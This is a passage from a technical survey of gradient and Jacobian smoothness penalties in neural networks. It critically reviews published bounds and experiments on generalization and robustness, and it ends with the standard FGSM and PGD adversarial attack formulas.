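Khromov and Singh used no smoothness penalty, so their evidence does not transfer directly to penalized training. Without a penalty, no term in the objective targets the derivative at the training examples, so they can serve as a fair sample of the region around them. A penalty reduces the derivative at exactly those examples. The norm could then fall there while the network stayed steep elsewhere, in which case the lower estimate would no longer be reliable. The penalty also targets the average squared norm, whereas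 the estimate depends on the largest norm.

Networks can become smoother without any penalty. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Both estimates rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, then fell as the networks grew wider. Khromov and Singh suggest that this may be one reason explicit Lipschitz regularization is little used in practice.

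### A steep function with no penalty

The main objection to penalizing derivatives only at the data needs just two training points. Let the inputs be 0 and 1, with targets 0 and 1. A straight line fits both and has slope 1 everywhere. Two ReLU units can fit them with a ramp instead:

$$f(x) = 100\max(0,\, x - 0.495) - 100\max(0,\, x - 0.505).$$

This function is 0 up to $x = 0.495$, rises to 1 over a width of 0.01, and stays there. Its slope on the ramp is 100, but both training points lie on flat stretches, so the penalty is zero.

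The penalty therefore favours the steeper function. With squared error and a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty lowers the best straight line's slope to 0.71, so the line misses both targets slightly and has an objective of 0.071. The ramp's objective is exactly zero and stays zero as the ramp gets narrower and steeper.

Whether the steepness matters depends on where the ramp is. Suppose the function acts as a classifier that predicts the second class when the output exceeds 0.5:

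| Function | Squared slope at the data | Largest slope | Distance from 0 to the class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ramp from 0.495 to 0.505 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Ramp from 0.01 to 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 0.015 |

The ramp in the middle is as good a classifier as the line. With the other ramp, an input change of 0.015 is enough to flip the prediction at the first training point. The ordinary loss and the penalty are each the same for both ramps.

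A Lipschitz constraint of 1 rules out both ramps and leaves the straight line between the two points as the only function that fits the data. But the designer has to choose the limit well. With a limit of 0.5, no function fits both points, and the squared error cannot fall below 0.0625.

Another remedy is to apply the penalty at random points between the training examples, as some penalties for generative adversarial networks do. The squared slope averaged over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1 for the line and 100 for either ramp, because the ramp's squared slope is 10,000 over one hundredth of the interval. The line now has the lower penalty. However, a random point lands on the ramp only once in a hundred draws on average, so training rarely penalizes the steep slope.

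### Whether training finds such functions

Varga and colleagues raise the same objection to their own method. Their reply is that steep functions of this kind exist but that gradient descent does not end up at them. They tested this on a curve simple enough to plot. The training set had 100 random inputs between −1 and 1, with targets from $\sin(5x)$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The network had five layers of 64 ReLU units, easily enough to fit the noise. They penalized the slope at the training inputs with a random projection and measured the squared error against the noiseless curve at 900 evenly spaced inputs:

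| Penalty weight | Squared error ($10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 |
| 0.001 | 24.5 |
| 0.003 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 0.03 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 497.7 |

With a penalty weight of 0.03, the error was a tenth of what it was without the penalty. The smallest weight increased the error, and a weight of 0.3 flattened the curve so much that the error was more than four times the unpenalized error. In the plots, a larger weight made the whole curve smoother, including between training points.

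The absolute errors look too small. Estimating even a single constant from 100 measurements with this much noise gives an expected squared error of $10 \times 10^{-5}$, and the network had to recover a whole curve. Either the noise level or the unit is probably misprinted, though the tenfold improvement does not depend on the unit.

Varga and colleagues also checked that the network could represent a function that is flat around every training point. For each point, they added another 0.001 to its right with the same target, and the network fitted all the pairs. They conclude that the optimization process, rather than a lack of capacity, keeps the network from finding such solutions.

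This check also shows that gradient descent can reach a locally flat function when fitting the data requires one, so the paper's stronger claim that gradient descent is "unable to find" such solutions goes too far. A more cautious reading is that the penalty does little to push training towards them. In a ReLU network, the slope at a training point belongs to a whole linear piece, and the penalty reduces it by shrinking weights that usually affect other pieces too. To build a ramp, training would have to move the kinks to either side of a narrow gap, and the penalty provides no gradient to the biases to do this.

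Varga and colleagues cite, as further evidence of a global effect, that the loss-gradient penalty changes the total size of the weights. This is weak support, because a network with a steep region away from the training points would also have different weights from one without it.

A one-dimensional test doesn't settle what happens in higher dimensions. With 100 points on an interval of length 2, the average gap between neighbours is 0.02, so a function that fits the data has little room to go wrong between them. Covering a square at the same spacing takes 10,000 points, and no dataset could cover the space of images with 3,072 values that densely. An image classifier's output can therefore change along thousands of directions in which the training set has no examples.

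The sine curve is also gentle, with a slope that never exceeds 5, whereas a classifier has to switch from one class to another somewhere. An average error over a grid can miss a narrow jump between two grid points. The objection concerns the largest slope, which Varga and colleagues do not report.

### The error of the first-order approximation

Measuring penalized image classifiers away from their training data would give better evidence. Finlay and Oberman do some of this in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, as part of deriving two lower bounds on the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

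Both bounds use a loss that tracks the classifier's decision directly, the largest wrong output minus the correct one:

$$\ell(x) = \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x) - f_y(x).$$

$\ell(x)$ is negative when the prediction is right and 0 at a tie, so it must rise by $a = -\ell(x)$ before the prediction can change.

If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of this loss, an input change $v$ can raise the loss by at most $L\|v\|$. A change that causes an error must therefore satisfy

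$$\|v\| \;\ge\; \frac{a}{L}.$$

This is the L-bound. It uses the steepest slope anywhere, even if the network is nearly flat around the image in question.

Their second bound starts from the gradient at the image itself. A gradient predicts the loss nearby only to first order, so the bound has to allow for the error of that prediction. The allowance is the largest error over all inputs and all changes up to length $\varepsilon$:

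$$\omega(\varepsilon) = \sup_{x,\;\|v\|\le\varepsilon}\; \ell(x+v) - \big[\ell(x) + v^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big].$$

Within distance $\varepsilon$ of the image, the loss can rise by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|$ from the slope and $\omega(\varepsilon)$ from the error. The prediction is safe up to distance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\frac{a - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|} \;\ge\; \varepsilon .$$

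This is the ω-bound. Suppose $a = 1$, the gradient at the image has length 2, and the steepest gradient anywhere has length 10. The L-bound guarantees a distance of 0.1. The local gradient alone would give an estimate of 0.5, which ignores any upward curve in the loss. If $\omega(\varepsilon) = 5\varepsilon^2$, the ω-bound guarantees 0.29.

The ramp shows why the error term is necessary. The gradient is zero at the first training point, so every distance would be safe according to a purely local estimate. But for an input just before the foot of the ramp, a step of length $\varepsilon$ raises the output by $100\varepsilon$. The output needs to rise by 0.5, so the ω-bound guarantees a distance of only 0.005, the same as the L-bound. A small gradient at the data is therefore not enough for robustness. $\omega$ must also be small, and $a$ must stay large. Shrinking the gradient and $a$ together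 does not improve robustness, and is one form of gradient masking.

For real networks, no one can compute $L$ or $\omega$ exactly. Finlay and Oberman sampled the largest values they could find in batches of data and extrapolated with a distribution designed for extremes. They compared the results with the closest misclassified inputs that a set of attacks could find. For CIFAR-10, the average distances were:

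| Training | L-bound | ω-bound | Closest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.006 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The distance the attacks needed was twenty times the L-bound without a penalty, and less than three times the L-bound with the stronger penalty.

These bounds are not certificates, because they rest on estimates. In a separate test that limited the change to each pixel value to 2/255, the ω-bound put the error rate of a network trained with a penalty weight of 0.1 at no more than 19.4 per cent. The attacks raised it to 24.9 per cent, so some images classed as safe under the bound were not. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge such failures and attribute them to the difficulty of estimating $\omega$.

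The estimates still provide some evidence against the ramp objection. With a penalty weight of 1, the average gradient length fell from 3.05 to 0.35, while the largest fell from 122 to 1.33. The error term $\omega(0.5)$ fell from 1.80 to 0.02. If the penalty had only moved the steepness a short distance away from the images, $\omega$ should have stayed large. Part of the smoothness may come from a worse fit, since the network's error on unaltered images rose from 4.4 to 20.3 per cent. But with a weight of 0.1, where the error was 8.0 per cent, $\omega(0.5)$ still fell to 0.08.

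These measurements cover only the area close to the images. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about two grey levels, far less than the difference between two typical photographs. Sampling can also miss a narrow steep direction among 3,072 dimensions. These experiments used the finite-difference version of the penalty, which compares the loss at two inputs 0.01 apart, so the results may not carry over to an exact derivative.

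### Generalization bounds that use the Jacobian

The Jacobian near the data also appears in theorems about generalization, the difference between a classifier's error rate on its training examples and on new ones. The theorem of Sokolić and colleagues builds on their margin bound from the first section, which they also state in weaker forms. If $o$ is the distance from a training example's outputs to the nearest tie, its margin $\gamma$ satisfies

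$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{o}{\sup_{\text{ball}}\|J\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{o}{\sup_{\text{hull}}\|J\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{o}{\prod_\ell \|W_\ell\|_2} .$$

The first expression takes the largest Jacobian norm in a ball around the example, with the margin as the radius. The second takes the largest norm over the convex hull of the input space, which includes every point between two possible inputs. The last uses the product of layer norms, a bound that holds everywhere. Each bound is easier to apply than the one before it, but weaker.

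The paper's definition of the score $o$ mistakenly multiplies the correct class's lead by $\sqrt{2}$, but the distance to a tie is the lead divided by $\sqrt{2}$. For the example Jacobian and logits of (2, 1, 0), the printed definition would guarantee a margin of 0.61, more than the true margin of 0.45. The corrected definition guarantees 0.31.

To get from margins to new examples, Sokolić and colleagues cover the input space with balls of radius $\gamma/2$. Two inputs in the same ball are at most $\gamma$ apart. If one is a training example with margin greater than $\gamma$, the classifier gives both the same prediction. Errors on new examples can then exceed training errors only because the training set represents some combinations of ball and class too heavily and others too lightly. With $K$ such combinations and $m$ training examples, the generalization error is, with high probability,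 at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2K\log 2}{m}} .$$

The bound does not grow with the network's depth or width, but $K$ can be enormous. Sokolić and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$. $K$ is then the number of classes times $(2C_M/\gamma)^k$, where $C_M$ describes the shape of the surface. With ten classes, $C_M = 1$ and a margin $\gamma$ of 0.1, $K$ is 4,000 on a two-dimensional surface, and with 60,000 training examples the bound on the generalization error is about 30 percentage points. On a ten-dimensional surface $K$ is about $10^{14}$, and the bound is uninformative unless there are more training examples than that. The theorem explains why a larger margin should help, but it does not predict the error of a real image classifier.

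The theorem requires a small Jacobian throughout the ball, but the penalty that Sokolić and colleagues derive from it measures the Jacobian only at the centre. For either ramp, the Jacobian is zero at the centre, but the ball around the first training point reaches the ramp, where the slope is 100. The theorem then guarantees a margin of only 0.005.

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, prove a bound that needs Jacobians only at the training examples. Earlier bounds of this kind depended on the product of the layer norms, and other researchers had shown that the product is unavoidable for a standard family of proofs if one knows only the sizes of the weights. Wei and Ma therefore add information about how the network behaves on its training data. With logarithmic factors left out, the simplified version of their theorem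 limits the test error to roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left[\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\gamma} + r^3\sigma^2\Big)\,t\,A + r^2\sigma B\right] + r\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $r$ the number of weight matrices and $\delta$ the allowed probability that the bound fails. The quantity $t$ is the largest norm of any training input or hidden layer, and $A$ and $B$ grow with the size of the weights. The margin $\gamma$ is now the smallest lead of the correct class at the output, rather than a distance in input space. Finally, $\sigma$ is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian between any two layers, adjacent or not.

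The network can be steep away from the training examples, so in their proof Wei and Ma replace the loss, which lies between 0 and 1, with a modified loss that rises to 1 wherever a hidden layer or a Jacobian is much larger than it ever is on the training set. The modified loss is never below the original and equals it at every training example. It also changes slowly everywhere, because it is constant wherever the network would be too steep. By standard arguments, its average on new examples is therefore close to its average on the training set, and the original loss's average on new examples is no higher.

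The theorem therefore allows steep regions, provided that new examples rarely fall in them. This is enough for test accuracy, where new examples come from the same distribution as the training set, but it does not protect against an attacker who searches for steep regions.

The argument depends on the Jacobians between hidden layers. In the ramp network, the input gradient is zero at both training points, so a penalty on the input gradient alone would also be zero. But the output layer has weights of 100 and −100, which give it a spectral norm of 141. Since $\sigma$ covers single layers, it is at least 141, and the bound is correspondingly poor.

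The advantage over a product of norms appears only in deep networks. Suppose every weight matrix has norm 2, and no Jacobian between layers exceeds 2 on the training data. With ten layers, $r^3\sigma^2$ is 4,000, while the product of norms is 1,024. With fifty layers, $r^3\sigma^2$ is 500,000, while the product is about $10^{15}$. Wei and Ma's full theorem is less crude than this simplified version because it keeps the individual Jacobians separate.

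The theorem also assumes that the network classifies every training example correctly and that its activation functions are smooth, which excludes ReLU. Wei and Ma sketch a version for ReLU networks, but that bound becomes large when the input to any unit is close to zero, where the unit switches on or off.

Wei and Ma also tried a penalty based on the theorem, using a 16-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It penalizes the gradient of the correct class's margin with respect to selected hidden layers, ignoring any layer where the squared norm of that gradient is below 0.1. The penalty lowered the test error from 5.98 to 5.46 per cent with a low learning rate, from 10.44 to 8.25 per cent without data augmentation, and from 6.20 to 5.57 per cent when layer normalization replaced batch normalization. The standard setting had a lower error than all three, 4.43 per cent without the penalty,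 but Wei and Ma do not report a result with the penalty there. The gains suggest that controlling hidden-layer Jacobians is useful when other regularization is weak, but the experiment does not test the bound itself.

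## Effects on test accuracy

The generalization bounds suggest that networks with a small Jacobian norm near the data should tend to have low test error. Researchers have tested this in two ways, and papers often don't distinguish between the results. Some trained many networks with standard methods and checked whether those with smaller Jacobian norms made fewer mistakes on new examples. Others added a penalty to reduce the norm and checked whether test accuracy rose. A correlation in the first kind of study does not guarantee a gain in the second, because another factor, such as better training data, may lower both the norm and the error.

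### Networks with small Jacobians

Novak and colleagues tested whether sensitivity to the input correlates with generalization in thousands of fully connected networks, trained on four image datasets with different architectures, optimizers and other settings. They measured the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities with respect to the input, and counted how many linear pieces of the network an input crosses as it moves along a path. The Jacobian norm correlated well with generalization. When they changed one factor at a time, random labels and full-batch training gave larger Jacobian norms and worse generalization, while data augmentation and ReLU units gave smaller norms and better generalization.

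Training on random labels shows how a large Jacobian norm can correlate with poor test accuracy without causing it. When two similar images have different labels, a network's output has to change sharply between them to fit both. The same network does badly on new images because random labels carry no information about them, and reducing its Jacobian norm would not supply that information.

Novak and colleagues also found that the norm helps predict which test images a network will misclassify. This is probably partly because confident predictions are usually more accurate and the softmax is nearly flat around them. The norm could therefore predict errors even if the logits were equally steep everywhere.

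The correlation also depends on whether one measures the Jacobian on training or test data. In the MNIST networks that Sokolić and colleagues trained with rescaled weight rows, greater depth improved test accuracy and lowered the Jacobian's largest spectral norm on the training set, but raised it on the test set. From the test set alone, one would have concluded that networks with larger Jacobian norms generalized better.

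### How ordinary training limits the Jacobian

Ordinary training can keep input derivatives small with no penalty at all. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, trace this to the first layer, where weights and inputs are multiplied together. Write a network with one output as $f(x) = g(W_1x)$, and let $u$ be the gradient of $g$ with respect to $W_1x$. Then

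$$\nabla_x f = W_1^\top u, \qquad \nabla_{W_1} f = u\,x^\top .$$

The second expression has Frobenius norm $\|u\|\,\|x\|$, so

$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\|_F .$$

If a network's output is insensitive to its first-layer weights, the output is also insensitive to the input, unless those weights are large or the input is close to zero.

The step size limits the weight derivatives. If the network fits every example exactly and the loss is half the squared error, the curvature of the loss along any direction in weight space is the average squared derivative of the output along that direction. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, because each step overshoots by more than the last. For a one-unit tanh network that fits a single example at $x = 0.5$ with $w = 1$, a step size of 0.1 limits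 the curvature to 20, the weight derivative to about 4.5 and the input derivative to about 8.9. Ma and Ying extend the argument to stochastic gradient descent, where the random batches add further restrictions.

In *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022) define geometric complexity as the average squared Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian over the training set, which is the Jacobian penalty without $\lambda$. They argue that many common practices keep it low, including weight penalties, input noise, a preference for flat minima and the choice of initial weights.

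Hoffman and colleagues found that weight decay alone lowered the average Jacobian norm of a small convolutional network on MNIST from 32.9 to 4.6. A well-chosen standard training recipe may therefore already provide much of the benefit of a Jacobian penalty, so experiments that compare the penalty with a poorly regularized network will overstate its value.

### Gains on small training sets

Drucker and Le Cun reported that double backpropagation significantly improved test performance on several architectures and test sets, especially for architectures that already performed well. The penalty also left the networks with smaller weights, so weight decay is an important comparison because it might have produced some of the same improvement.

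Varga and colleagues compared weight decay with two gradient penalties by training networks on 2,000 MNIST digits. Without weight decay or a gradient penalty, test accuracy was 97.25 per cent. Weight decay raised it to 97.40, the projected Jacobian penalty to 97.69 and the loss-gradient penalty to 97.95. Adding weight decay to either penalty made almost no difference. They averaged ten runs, each with a new random training set, and the standard deviations were between 0.11 and 0.22 points, so the penalties' advantage over weight decay is unlikely to be chance.

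They also compared the penalties with dropout and batch normalization, again on 2,000 digits:

| Network | No gradient penalty (%) | Jacobian penalty (%) | Loss-gradient penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96.99 | 97.59 | 97.56 |
| Batch normalization | 96.89 | 96.94 | 96.89 |
| Dropout | 97.29 | 97.65 | 97.98 |

On the small MNIST task, each penalty did better than dropout alone, and dropout combined with the loss-gradient penalty did best, removing about a third of the plain network's errors. Neither penalty helped when the network used batch normalization. Varga and colleagues treat this as specific to that task, since the penalties did help a residual network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10.

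On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, that network scored 55.63 per cent without a gradient penalty, 57.45 with the loss-gradient penalty and 59.24 with the projected Jacobian penalty. The standard deviations over ten runs were 2.06, 1.79 and 1.48 points. The Jacobian penalty's gain of 3.61 points is about four and a half standard errors, while the loss-gradient penalty's gain is only about two.

Varga and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay, dropout and training length for the network without a penalty, then searched only over the penalty's weight, so the comparison was fair to the baseline. For MNIST, they chose this weight using 10,000 held-out images. They describe no held-out set for CIFAR-10, so the reported score may be the best test score among the nine settings they tried. If all nine were equally good, picking the highest score would add about 0.7 points, which is too little to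 explain the gain.

However, the much simpler confidence penalty did almost as well. It discourages a network from assigning very high probabilities and needs no input derivatives. It reached 58.30 per cent on the same CIFAR-10 task, which is 0.94 points lower, and that difference could easily be chance. Since a Jacobian penalty also discourages large logits, some of its benefit may come from that rather than from smoothing the function. On MNIST, the confidence penalty reached 97.57 per cent alone, the loss-gradient penalty reached 97.89 alone, and the two together reached 98.07, which suggests that their effects are not identical.

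Hoffman and colleagues tested even smaller training sets, using 15 runs for each. With 30 CIFAR-10 images per class, the Jacobian penalty raised accuracy from 26.6 to 30.0 per cent. Dropout reached 31.4, weight decay made no difference, and all three together reached 33.4. With 30 MNIST digits per class, the penalty raised accuracy from 90.4 to 91.3 per cent, compared with 91.2 for weight decay and 91.6 for dropout. The penalty did not give the highest accuracy on MNIST even though they had tuned its weight for that dataset and taken the other two settings from standard implementations.

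### How the gain changes with more data

Sokolić and colleagues tested the penalty over a wider range of training-set sizes. They first used fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged results over five random training sets. They tuned the weights of both weight decay and the Jacobian penalty on a separate validation set, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons in the literature. The Jacobian penalty gave higher accuracy every time. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained with the penalty on 20,000 examples matched the accuracy of one trained with weight decay on 50,000.

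Their convolutional networks gave a similar result. LaRED is a set of depth images of 81 hand gestures. In the results below, the same six people appear in both the training and test sets. The comparison network used weight decay on MNIST and LaRED, and batch normalization on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training examples | Comparison network (%) | With Jacobian penalty (%) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
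| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.00 | 96.03 | 34% |
| | 50,000 | 99.10 | 99.35 | 28% |
| LaRED | 2,000 | 61.40 | 63.56 | 6% |
| | 50,000 | 97.18 | 97.54 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 60.86 | 66.15 | 14% |
| | 50,000 | 87.44 | 88.95 | 12% |

Every gain in percentage points shrinks as the training set grows, and the paper concludes that the penalty is most effective when data are limited. However, the comparison network makes fewer errors with more data, which leaves fewer for the penalty to remove. The share of errors that the penalty removes barely changes on CIFAR-10, falls slightly on MNIST and doubles on LaRED, so the penalty is not obviously less effective on larger training sets.

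The tables give no standard deviations, which matters most where the gains are small. For instance, the last MNIST improvement is only 25 test images out of 10,000. The CIFAR-10 comparison is also weaker than the others because the baseline network had no tuned penalty of its own.

Residual networks gained more, with accuracy rising from 55.69 to 62.79 per cent on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and from 71.79 to 78.70 per cent on 10,000. These experiments used the per-layer approximation, so they do not test a penalty on the full Jacobian. The baselines were also poor. With 2,500 images and no penalty, the simpler convolutional network in the table scored 60.86 per cent, five points above the residual network. Much of the gain came from reducing severe overfitting in a large network.

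In Varga and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the effect of the penalties shrank as the training set grew, but was still visible at 20,000 examples. The Jacobian penalty outperformed the confidence penalty on small training sets but not on larger ones. The loss-gradient penalty did best at every size.

### Full training sets

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and several groups have used all of them. Their results disagree on whether a penalty helps:

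| Study | Penalty | Data augmentation | Without penalty (%) | With penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolić and colleagues | Jacobian of the probabilities | none described | 87.44 | 88.95 |
| Sokolić and colleagues | Per-layer approximation | yes | 93.34 | 94.32 |
| Varga and colleagues | Loss gradient | yes | 93.71 | 94.14 |
| Varga and colleagues | Projected Jacobian of the logits | yes | 93.71 | 93.74 |
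| Hoffman and colleagues | Projected Jacobian of the logits | none described | 76.8 | 75.4 |

The results from Varga and colleagues are for the best of seven penalty weights, each run once. Every weight of the loss-gradient penalty except the largest beat the baseline, but all were compared with the same baseline run. If that run had unusually low accuracy by chance, every weight would look good. Raising the weight a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, increased accuracy only from 93.98 to 94.14 per cent, so the gain over the baseline hardly depended on the weight.

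In single runs with the Jacobian penalty, accuracy fell from 93.74 per cent at a weight of 0.0001 to 92.49 at 0.03, then rose to 93.14 when the weight more than tripled. A stronger penalty is unlikely to have restored accuracy, so the rise is probably noise. That rise of 0.65 points is larger than the loss-gradient penalty's best gain of 0.43. Varga and colleagues conclude that gradient regularization improves accuracy even with data augmentation. Their experiment supports this only tentatively for the loss-gradient penalty and not at all for the Jacobian penalty.

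On ImageNet, Sokolić and colleagues found a large effect that mostly disappeared with data augmentation. They trained an 18-layer residual network on reduced images, again with the per-layer approximation:

| Training | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.82 | 28.29 | 61.53 |
| Jacobian penalty | 59.52 | 35.69 | 23.83 |
| Augmentation | 59.89 | 46.75 | 13.14 |
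| Augmentation and penalty | 59.54 | 47.51 | 12.03 |

Without augmentation, the penalty reduced the gap between training and test accuracy by 37.7 points, mostly by lowering training accuracy by 30 points. Test accuracy rose by only 7.4 points. The theory of generalization error predicts a smaller gap, but users care about test accuracy. Augmentation alone raised test accuracy by 18.5 points, and adding the penalty raised it by only another 0.8 points.

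These results agree with Wei and Ma's experiments, where a penalty on hidden-layer Jacobians helped most when other regularization was weak. The results also leave open whether the penalty gives a large image classifier any benefit beyond that of data augmentation.

### A smaller Jacobian and lower accuracy

The experiment by Hoffman and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that smaller Jacobians cause better generalization. They trained the same network with different regularizers and measured both its accuracy and its Jacobian norm on test images. With the full training sets, averaged over five runs, the results were:

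| Regularizer | MNIST norm | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 norm | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 98.9 | 115.1 | 76.8 |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 99.2 | 29.4 | 77.8 |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 98.6 | 184.2 | 80.7 |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 99.0 | 4.0 | 75.4 |
| All three | 1.2 | 99.1 | 5.2 | 78.6 |

On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty reduced the Jacobian norm thirtyfold and left accuracy almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the norm from 115.1 to 4.0 and accuracy by 1.4 points, a drop well outside the 95 per cent confidence intervals. This network had the lowest norm and the lowest accuracy of those compared. Dropout produced the highest of both, raising the norm to 184.2 and accuracy to 80.7 per cent.

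A small Jacobian is neither necessary nor sufficient for good accuracy. Dropout must improve generalization in some other way, and the Jacobian penalty made the data harder to fit, which outweighed any benefit from smoothing the network. Accuracy with all three regularizers was 2.1 points lower than with dropout alone. Weight decay helped on its own, so the Jacobian penalty is the likelier cause of the drop, though no run combined dropout and weight decay without the Jacobian penalty.

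The table does not directly contradict the correlation Novak and colleagues found, because they measured the Jacobian of the probabilities, which responds differently to the scale of the logits. Scaling up the logits increases the norm in the table without changing the predictions. The network with dropout may simply have had larger logits, in which case its norm is a poor indicator of how close its inputs were to a class boundary. Dividing the norm by the winning class's lead would have removed this effect.

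A bigger problem is that Hoffman and colleagues reused all their MNIST settings on CIFAR-10 without tuning. The penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.01 was probably too large. Half this weight times the squared Jacobian norm of the unpenalized network is about 5 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10, so the same $\lambda$ initially produced a penalty about twelve times larger on CIFAR-10. Varga and colleagues also needed a weight ten times smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In their runs on the full CIFAR-10 set, weights on either side of Hoffman's effective value of 0.005 lowered accuracy by 0.2 and 0.7 points, though differences in networks and input scaling make the comparison rough.

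The best weight also depends on the amount of training data. The same untuned penalty raised the same network's accuracy by 3.4 points with 30 images per class but lowered it by 1.4 points with 5,000. Many functions fit a small training set, and a preference for smooth ones can guide the choice among them. More examples narrow that choice, so the preference is less useful, and a strong penalty starts to rule out functions that fit well. Forcing the norm down by a factor of 29 was harmful in this setting, but a smaller reduction might still help. A search over $\lambda$ at each training-set size would show whether it does for this network.

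### Test data from a different source

The test images in these experiments came from the same source as the training images. Smoothness might matter more for test images from a different source, because those differ in ways the training set did not cover.

Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and tested them on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, after enlarging its 16 by 16 pixel images to MNIST's 28 by 28. Accuracy on USPS was 80.4 per cent without regularization, 81.3 with the Jacobian penalty, 81.9 with dropout and 83.3 with weight decay. The confidence intervals for the Jacobian penalty and the unregularized network overlap, so the experiment does not show that the penalty improves accuracy on its own.

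Dropout, weight decay and the Jacobian penalty together raised test accuracy by 5.3 points, to 85.7 per cent. This equals the sum of their separate gains, so the Jacobian penalty would account for about 0.9 points if the effects were additive. Hoffman and colleagues did not train a network with only dropout and weight decay, so the penalty's actual contribution to the combined gain is unknown.

The LaRED gestures provide a larger test. Sokolić and colleagues trained on images of six people and tested on four others:

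| Training examples | Weight decay (%) | Jacobian penalty (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 31.53 | 32.62 | 1.09 |
| 5,000 | 38.11 | 39.62 | 1.51 |
| 10,000 | 41.18 | 42.85 | 1.67 |
| 50,000 | 45.12 | 46.78 | 1.66 |

Here the gain does not shrink with more data, probably because more images of the same six people provide little information about how others hold their hands. With 50,000 examples, the network with weight decay was 52 points less accurate on new people than on familiar ones, but the penalty recovered less than two of those points. A derivative at a training image describes only the effect of small changes to that image, while an image of a different person's hand may differ from it in many pixels.

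### Transformers and sequence prediction

In *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, Raju (2026) found a trade-off between smoothness and prediction in a transformer. The paper examines why models of DNA, proteins and physical signals often represent similar inputs very differently. In the experiment, Raju added a Jacobian penalty to two small networks, a transformer with 3.4 million weights and a hybrid of attention and long convolutions with 4.5 million. Both learned to predict the next value in synthetic signals such as sine waves and damped oscillations. Raju divided the range of values into 256 bins, so the task had the same form as predicting the next token of a text.

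The penalty was the Frobenius norm, without squaring, of the Jacobian of the hidden states with respect to the input embeddings. Raju increased its weight from 0.001 to 1 and recorded the validation loss along with a stability score, which averages four measures of how well the distances between representations are preserved. For the transformer:

| Penalty weight | Stability score | Validation loss |
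|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.467 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.474 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.484 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.491 | 1.07 |

A loss of 0.81 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.44 for the correct bin, and a loss of 1.07 to 0.34. The penalty made predictions clearly worse, while the stability score rose by only 0.024, the same size as the spread Raju reports around the unpenalized transformer's average of 0.466. The hybrid network's predictions worsened much less. Its loss rose from 0.002 without a penalty to 0.003 at the largest weight, so it still gave the correct bin a probability of about 0.997. Its stability score rose from 0.472 to 0.491.

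Raju concludes that the trade-off is intrinsic to training on discrete tokens. The transformer sweep cannot establish this, because it includes no network that predicts continuous values, trained with the same penalty. Image classifiers also lose accuracy when a penalty is too strong, even though their inputs are continuous. The sweep also has no run with a penalty weight of zero, so it does not show whether the weakest penalty raised or lowered the validation loss.

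The result is harder to apply to other Jacobian penalties because of the choice of derivative. Unless a normalization layer fixes the scale of the hidden states, a network can lower the penalty by shrinking them and increasing its output weights, with no gain in smoothness. Because the signals were synthetic, it is also unclear what would happen with text, where a network has far more to learn and the training set covers much less of what the network could encounter.

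## Effects on robustness to noise and attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Networks with ordinary training are easy to fool this way. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested a network that classified 84 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero when an attacker could change each colour value by 1/255, a single grey level. Smoothness penalties are an obvious candidate defence because they reduce the sensitivity that such attacks exploit.

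### Attacks that follow the input gradient

Training keeps the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell).$$

Every input value moves up or down by $\delta$, whichever raises the loss to first order. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient at each one:

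$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\delta\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_t))\big).$$

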